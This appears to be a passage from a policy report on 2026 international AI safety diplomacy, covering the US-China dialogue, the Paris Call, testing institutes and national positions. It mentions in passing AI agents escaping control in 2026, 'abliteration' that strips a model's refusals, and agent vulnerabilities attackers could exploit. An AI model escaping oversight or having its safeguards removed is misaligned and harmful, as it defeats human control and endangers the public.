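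The new talks began at a more senior level. American and Chinese leaders met on 20 September 2026, four days before Trump was due to meet Xi, and promised further discussions on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. On 25 September the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios (September 2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American side said both governments had accepted the name. The Chinese statement a day later used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead, according to The Express Tribune (September 2026) in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

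The two names may differ only because each government prefers its own wording, but they could also hide a disagreement about scope. A dialogue on superintelligence would deal mainly with systems more capable than today's, while one on AI could focus on deepfakes, trade or military drones. An incident channel needs an even narrower understanding. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese company's servers, officials on both sides have to agree that the channel covers this kind of event, and know whom to call.

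A channel between governments also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments are most tempted to refuse contact during a dispute, which is when they most need a channel. The obvious precaution is to use the channel routinely for minor incidents, so that a call doesn't look like an escalation.

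### The Paris Call

Macron convened the next meeting on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in Paris or by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included heads of state or government from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined, along with Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

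Six governments signed the Paris Declaration at its launch, according to the better-supported count: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Canadian prime minister's office listed these six, as NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gives the same list. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Its nine names match the list of governments that attended, so its compiler may have mistaken attendees for signatories. The three could also have signed later, since the declaration was open to new signatories.

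Five of those six governments had already backed the September statement. France was the only new one, so what the Paris Call added was mainly companies. Ten signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana. Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta did not sign.

The French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to unite companies' commitments behind an international response to the most advanced models. That description is generous, because sixteen companies had already made commitments at Seoul, and the Paris signatories cited them in the text published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The new text is stronger than the Seoul commitments on some points but weaker on an important one, because it doesn't repeat the promise to abandon a model whose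 risks a company can't control. A comparison with the September statement shows where governments and companies found common ground.

| Subject | What leaders asked for in September | What signatories accepted in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory tests before release, with enough access for independent evaluators | Developers support outside evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
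| Results | Common standards and more transparency | A common evaluation framework; non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a public repository |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious safety incidents | Work on common categories and timely sharing of serious cyber and control incidents |
| International body | Explore an institution for standards, verification and crossed thresholds | Explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help |
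| Stopping a model | Nothing specific | Mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use |

The promise about shutdown is the most interesting because it covers training and internal use, which conditions on sales can't. However, developers didn't say when they would use the shutdown mechanism, and a company can install one without agreeing on what should trigger it. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't apply to copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

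Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They made no specific promise to prevent it. The wording had to suit Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models, and the signatories mentioned the risk alongside the benefits of open development.

Governments also promised to give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without retaliation, and they recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The whistleblower promise is among the easiest to check, because within a year or two anyone will be able to see whether the six governments have opened such channels.

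CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. In its earlier textbook, CeSIA accepts that voluntary measures can respond to new problems faster than regulation, but argues that companies may lack reasons to consider wider harm to society and may face pressure from competitors. The Paris Call does not change those incentives. The French announcement specified neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

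The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This could be a serious obligation in a country with demanding standards, though companies would mostly have had to meet those standards anyway, and it adds nothing in a country without them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. That is realistic, but it does not address the countries that lack demanding standards.

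The call would have been much harder to sign if it had included a few shared limits. Microsoft or Anthropic might have refused a rule that could stop their next model while Google and Meta stayed free to continue. A declaration without limits still gives outsiders a public text to hold companies to. The repository of test results would be useful even if the meeting produced nothing else, but how useful depends on who decides which findings are sensitive. If the developers decide, they may leave out the least reassuring results.

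### Promises and results

Critics of this record say that about a decade of promises has changed little. The promises date back to principles that researchers drew up at Asilomar, California, in 2017 and others that governments adopted through the OECD in 2019. By late 2026, no international agreement in force had stopped a company from training or releasing a frontier model, or prevented that year's escapes by AI agents. The critics are right if the measure is whether the declarations limited frontier development.

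The case for the other side rests on testing. In early 2023 no government had a public body that could examine a frontier model in depth. Three years later there were several, and their work has led to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These results are small compared with the risks leaders discuss at summits, but they are the clearest examples of government testing bodies making models safer.

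Testers' access to models has been less secure. After Bletchley, companies were slow to give the British institute early access. By the end of 2024, though, the American and British institutes had jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. No treaty guaranteed this access, and a government could easily interrupt it, as the United States did in June 2026 with its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, Macron welcomed Washington's recognition of the danger of frontier models but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026).

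G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes the scheme's purpose as stronger defence against cyberattacks. A partner that can use a model to find holes in its own software doesn't necessarily get the deeper access that evaluators need to study how the model behaves. Access to the models resumed but did not become a right, and by September Britain's institute was again without Anthropic's latest one.

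It is much harder to know how much of this the declarations caused. Britain set up the taskforce that became its institute in mid-2023, several months before the summit. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House they would let outside experts test their models. Anthropic published its first scaling policy, a plan for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. The summits may therefore have recorded what governments and companies were going to do anyway.

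Signing international AI declarations does not predict which countries built testing capacity. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but had no official national AI safety institute by early 2025. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement that February but kept expanding its institute. The Trump administration rejected much of the diplomacy that had surrounded the American institute's creation, but kept the institute under a new name and mission. Domestic funding and political interest seem to have mattered more than international agreements.

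The best evidence that a declaration changed behaviour is still the rush of companies publishing frameworks just before the Paris deadline. Some of them had published nothing comparable before, and they had little other reason to publish in the same fortnight. But publishing a framework doesn't necessarily make a model safer. We also can't know whether, without the summits, the companies would have published later or never, or whether governments would have used the time to pass laws instead.

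## How governments' positions have been described, and what they have done

Politicians and journalists often sum up a government's AI policy in a short label, such as "honest broker". Many of these labels come from the government itself or from its critics, so they are worth comparing with what it has done. A government shows what it is prepared to do through what it has signed, what it has made binding at home, how much it spends on testing, and what it asks of other countries. These often suggest different conclusions about its position.

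### The United States

President Trump told leaders of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Two months earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and had again called fears about it a "hoax", as The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports. But in Shenzhen he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. So he accepts that there are risks but objects to other countries having a say in how the United States manages them.

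His government's decisions about what to sign mostly fit that position. It stayed out of the Paris summit statement of 2025, the September 2026 call for control and the Paris Call. It also missed the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and declined to join a declaration with passages on AI. In response, the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that the country "risks being left out". But that absence is weak evidence about AI policy, because it stemmed partly from American concerns about the host, South Africa.

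The US government has made other international agreements about AI, but it has avoided those that might limit its own developers. It joined the New Delhi declaration and agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. Four days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on technology supply chains with nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

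At home, the administration's main safety measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in each company, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Spending on testing is also low. According to the Associated Press, the American testing body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that puts innovation first.

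The administration has nevertheless taken close control of who sees American models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, the United States already reviews frontier models before its allies can test them. It does so by request rather than by law, and the stated purpose is to secure American systems.

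The US government also asks a lot of other countries. Three days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Beijing opposed them. Because the US government regulates foreigners' access to chips and models, it is more accurate to call it an opponent of international limits on American developers than an opponent of regulation.

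### China

Chinese leaders present their country as the one that wants to cooperate. Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on the day of the speech and, according to Global Times, called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In July, Xi had asked for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

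Some outsiders accept this description. An article on the Armenian news site Mitk says that China has shown much more interest in global AI agreements than the United States. It quotes Aled Lloyd Owen, who works for a responsible AI non-profit, as saying that China is taking the initiative by advocating relatively uncontroversial measures. He expects other supporters of cooperation to find this increasingly hard to ignore.

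The qualification "relatively uncontroversial" is important because China signed the broad declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but neither of the more specific texts of autumn 2026. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. A founder can shape an organisation's agenda, so the launch is good evidence that China wants influence over international rules, but little evidence of whether it would accept a limit on its own developers.

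Chinese official texts contain strong support for safety but no clear offer to slow down. EconoTimes notes that the foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism. A government can develop AI as fast as possible and still consider it "under human control". The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI-enabled devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are for using AI, not training larger models, but a government that expected to halt frontier development soon would be unlikely to set them.

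China has more binding domestic AI rules than the United States has at the federal level. Its AI testing is harder to compare because several organisations share the work.

Nobody has yet tested whether China is as cooperative as it has been described. As long as the United States opposes global limits, China can support cooperation without saying which limits it would accept. Its response to a proposal for a reciprocal cap with inspections would reveal much more about its position than another joint statement.

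### The United Kingdom

Andy Burnham himself called Britain an "honest broker" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. The Journal reports that he wanted Britain to help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, and that he thought it well placed to do so because it was America's closest ally and had deep ties to the EU. On the same day, he announced a partnership between a British military AI taskforce and the US Department of War, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. That partnership might reasonably make China doubt Britain's neutrality. However, Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House points out in the Mitk article that Britain and China have also had close exchanges on technology policy and cybersecurity.

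Britain did not sign the September statement. By the better-supported count, it did not sign the Paris Call at its launch either, although Burnham joined the meeting by video. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told reporters in September that the government feared formal agreements would alienate the White House at that stage. The pattern goes back to February 2025, when Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit statement. The United States also signed the two multilateral AI declarations that Britain signed in 2026, in New Delhi and San Francisco.

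The fear of alienating Washington may be exaggerated. Australia and Singapore both signed the September statement and, two months later, the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. Britain has more to lose because its testing institute depends on access to American models. But that access was already in trouble in September, and not signing the statement did not protect it.

Britain's claim to leadership is strongest in testing. The AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but could not get Anthropic's latest model. In November the government announced another £500 million, though not all of it is for testing. 10 Downing Street says the money must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

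British law is much weaker. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models, reports of incidents or any action when it disagrees with a company about safety. The government's cyber security bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers would learn more about attacks that use AI, but the bill would not require developers to report what their models do. In the Mitk article, Gina Neff of Cambridge University says the voluntary approach would be hard to defend to the British public if leading companies stopped cooperating.

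Britain is asking other countries to agree to things it doesn't yet require at home. The committee has called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A domestic law would make Britain's request more convincing and show other governments how the rules might work.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to use the G20 as Gordon Brown did after the 2008 financial crisis. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026), he explained that the G20 had formed small working groups, which settled principles for each country to put into effect. He wants leaders to agree an AI compact at their summit in Manchester, which is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

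He set out four principles to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

| Principle | What it would involve | Where agreement could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene | Almost any government can support this wording |
| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | No US federal law requires such reports |
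| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories | China objects to exposing model weights and training methods |
| AI for good | Developers keep powerful models with good actors and away from bad ones | Many Chinese and some French companies release models that anyone can download |

The first principle is nearly identical to what Xi asked for in Shenzhen 11 days earlier. Britain and China could therefore both support a text limited to human control, but it would settle very little. Verification and open models would be harder to negotiate.

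Burnham told the committee that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here" and described its job as convening. An unnamed senior figure who knew of the government's discussions told Politico, whose account enikos.gr summarises in Greek, that Britain had to build something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another source said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. A coalition of the willing starts without reluctant states, while the G20 includes the United States and China. The government hasn't made clear which approach it would choose if the two conflicted. One Labour MP called the effort a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

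Some people in the government want to proceed in two stages, according to the same account. Members would first agree on technical standards, many of which are already in development. The companies could largely oversee these standards themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at the AI Security Institute until August, thought even fully developed standards would take years.

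The timetable is hard to reconcile with Burnham's own warning. The Straits Times reports that he acknowledged the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit to act, and enikos.gr quotes him as saying that an agreement on guardrails by then would be too late. Yet the summit remained the target date for the compact. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling in under five months, it would grow more than fivefold by the time leaders met in Manchester.

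The G20 summit in Miami was unlikely to bring the date forward. Leaders were due to meet there on 14 and 15 December 2026 (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)), so there was no outcome to judge in early December. As host, the United States chose three priorities: less regulation, affordable energy, and innovation in AI and other new technologies (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026)). It also cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks (NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). British officials expected no separate session on AI and planned to raise the four principles in private.

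A Miami summit without an AI agreement would therefore be weak evidence about Britain's chances. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, told Politico that officials tend to shape the following year's deal at their first meetings in December or January and again in March. If the March 2027 meeting produces no draft text on verification or incident reports, the compact will probably be a statement of principles.

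The G20 adopted the Johannesburg declaration even though the United States stayed away and Argentina said it could not endorse the text. The declaration's passages on AI were mostly about using the technology for development. A frontier safety agreement adopted in the same way would not include the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

### France, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway

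These four governments all signed the Paris Call, and all but France signed the September statement. Supporters of a middle-power coalition usually mean these four when they talk about leadership.

France's strength is convening. After the November meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, Macron said that the participants had promised to improve independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, share warnings about serious incidents better and hold developers responsible. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended, which has some value even without an American signature because the United States might have ignored a meeting of middle powers altogether. France has been less consistent as a regulator. It lobbied against parts of the EU AI Act, and one of the companies that stood to benefit was French. France's testing institute, founded in early 2025, links existing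 public bodies rather than forming a large new one.

Canada's position has changed quickly. When it hosted the G7 in June 2025, the main AI result was a statement about prosperity. Shamir and Khullar note that Canada and Britain also agreed then on a partnership between their safety institutes and a memorandum between Britain and the Canadian AI company Cohere. By November 2026 Canada had signed both of the year's main texts on frontier safety. It has promised its institute C$50 million over five years, far less than Britain spends. Its previous general AI bill lapsed in Parliament in January 2025.

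The Netherlands and Norway have signed both texts, and Norway helped to write the first. Neither is home to a leading frontier developer, so signing required little of them. The Government of the Netherlands published the Paris text as a "diplomatic statement" from its foreign ministry, which suggests that the text creates few obligations. AI developers depend on advanced lithography machines, and the dominant maker of these machines, ASML, is a Dutch company. If the Netherlands offered to use its export licences to support a safety agreement, that would be a form of leadership that demands much more of it than signing.

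### The European Union

The EU has the strongest claim to lead on legislation. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. When von der Leyen signed the leaders' September 2026 call for mandatory testing on behalf of the Commission, the EU had already legislated part of what they wanted, although under the act developers mostly run the evaluations themselves. Her signature therefore carried more weight than those of governments without such a law.

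The EU has also been scaling back its regulation of AI. Shamir and Khullar reported in June 2025 that it had withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability and was considering postponing parts of the AI Act. A law that took effect in July 2026 then postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Those duties concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the delay leaves the obligations on frontier models in place. But it shows other governments that the EU may loosen its rules under commercial pressure.

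The EU can regulate frontier AI more easily because most of the companies affected are American. A strict European law can therefore be a genuine safety measure and still cost Europe fairly little, and American officials tend to notice the low cost.

### India and Japan

India hosted the New Delhi summit and joined the San Francisco Declaration, but did not sign either of the autumn's texts on frontier safety. NDTV Profit describes India as a bridge between rich and developing countries, and expects it to side with Washington on growth and technology while defending developing countries' interests. That fits its conduct so far, including its November 2025 AI guidelines, which relied on existing laws and voluntary measures and did not propose a new AI law. India mostly asks others for access to AI, so a safety agreement would have to offer that access for India to join.

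The G7 began the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's leadership, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use and contains no penalties for companies. After Macron's meeting, Sanae Takaichi called for more exchanges on risk assessment and mentioned the expertise of Japan's safety institute, Libnanews reports. Japan is therefore willing to share methods with other governments but wants to keep its own approach to oversight. It could probably join an agreement on testing well before one on limits.

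### Leaders and laggards

The four tests rarely give the same answer for any government.

| Government | Has done most on | Has done least on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Controlling access to its chips and models | Funding tests; accepting international limits |
| China | Proposing an international organisation | Saying which limits it would accept |
| Britain | Testing models | Passing a law; signing texts without the United States |
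| European Union | Binding rules | Keeping to its own timetable |
| France | Convening governments and companies | Supporting strict rules for its own industry |
| Canada, Netherlands, Norway | Signing texts on frontier safety | Offering to give something up |
| India, Japan | Hosting talks and sharing methods | Binding rules |

The labels "leader" and "laggard" are useful only if the speaker specifies the area of policy. Britain leads on testing and waits on treaties, both because its institute depends on American goodwill. That dependence gives ministers a motive to build expertise quietly and avoid texts that Washington dislikes. Since the government is funding testers and drafting standards, its approach is close to preparing to act. It would be closer if the government said what test result or incident would make it act.

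The United States isn't waiting in the same sense, because Trump has named no condition under which he would accept global rules. China supports such rules in general, but it's unclear which ones it would refuse.

Most governments have also led where doing so burdened them least. Countries without frontier developers signed the strongest texts, the EU wrote rules that apply mainly to foreign companies, and the United States restricted foreigners. These actions can still be sincere and useful, but observers should give more weight to measures that burden the country proposing them, such as a French proposal to regulate Mistral more strictly or an American one to fund testers properly.

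Labels also go out of date quickly. One British official told Politico that Burnham hadn't cared about AI at all when he took office in July 2026, but by September he had promised to put it at the heart of the G20. The United States helped found the network of safety institutes under Biden and dismissed international guardrails under Trump. A label usually describes the current leader's position, and negotiators planning a treaty for the 2030s can't assume the next leader will share it.

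### Public opinion

"I know how worried people are," Burnham told the UN in September, and surveys suggest that many people would support international rules. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that 76% expected international laws to regulate AI. For *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 whether they preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Some 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose speed. Neither survey asked respondents to weigh a particular treaty or consider what would happen if China didn't comply, so the results show support for rules in general rather than for any specific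 text.

People also differ in whom they trust to write the rules. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. All three surveys predate the escapes by AI agents in 2026, which may have increased support for regulation. The American exit poll of November 2026 suggests that AI now affects how people vote, but voters who are angry about local data centres don't necessarily support an agreement with China.
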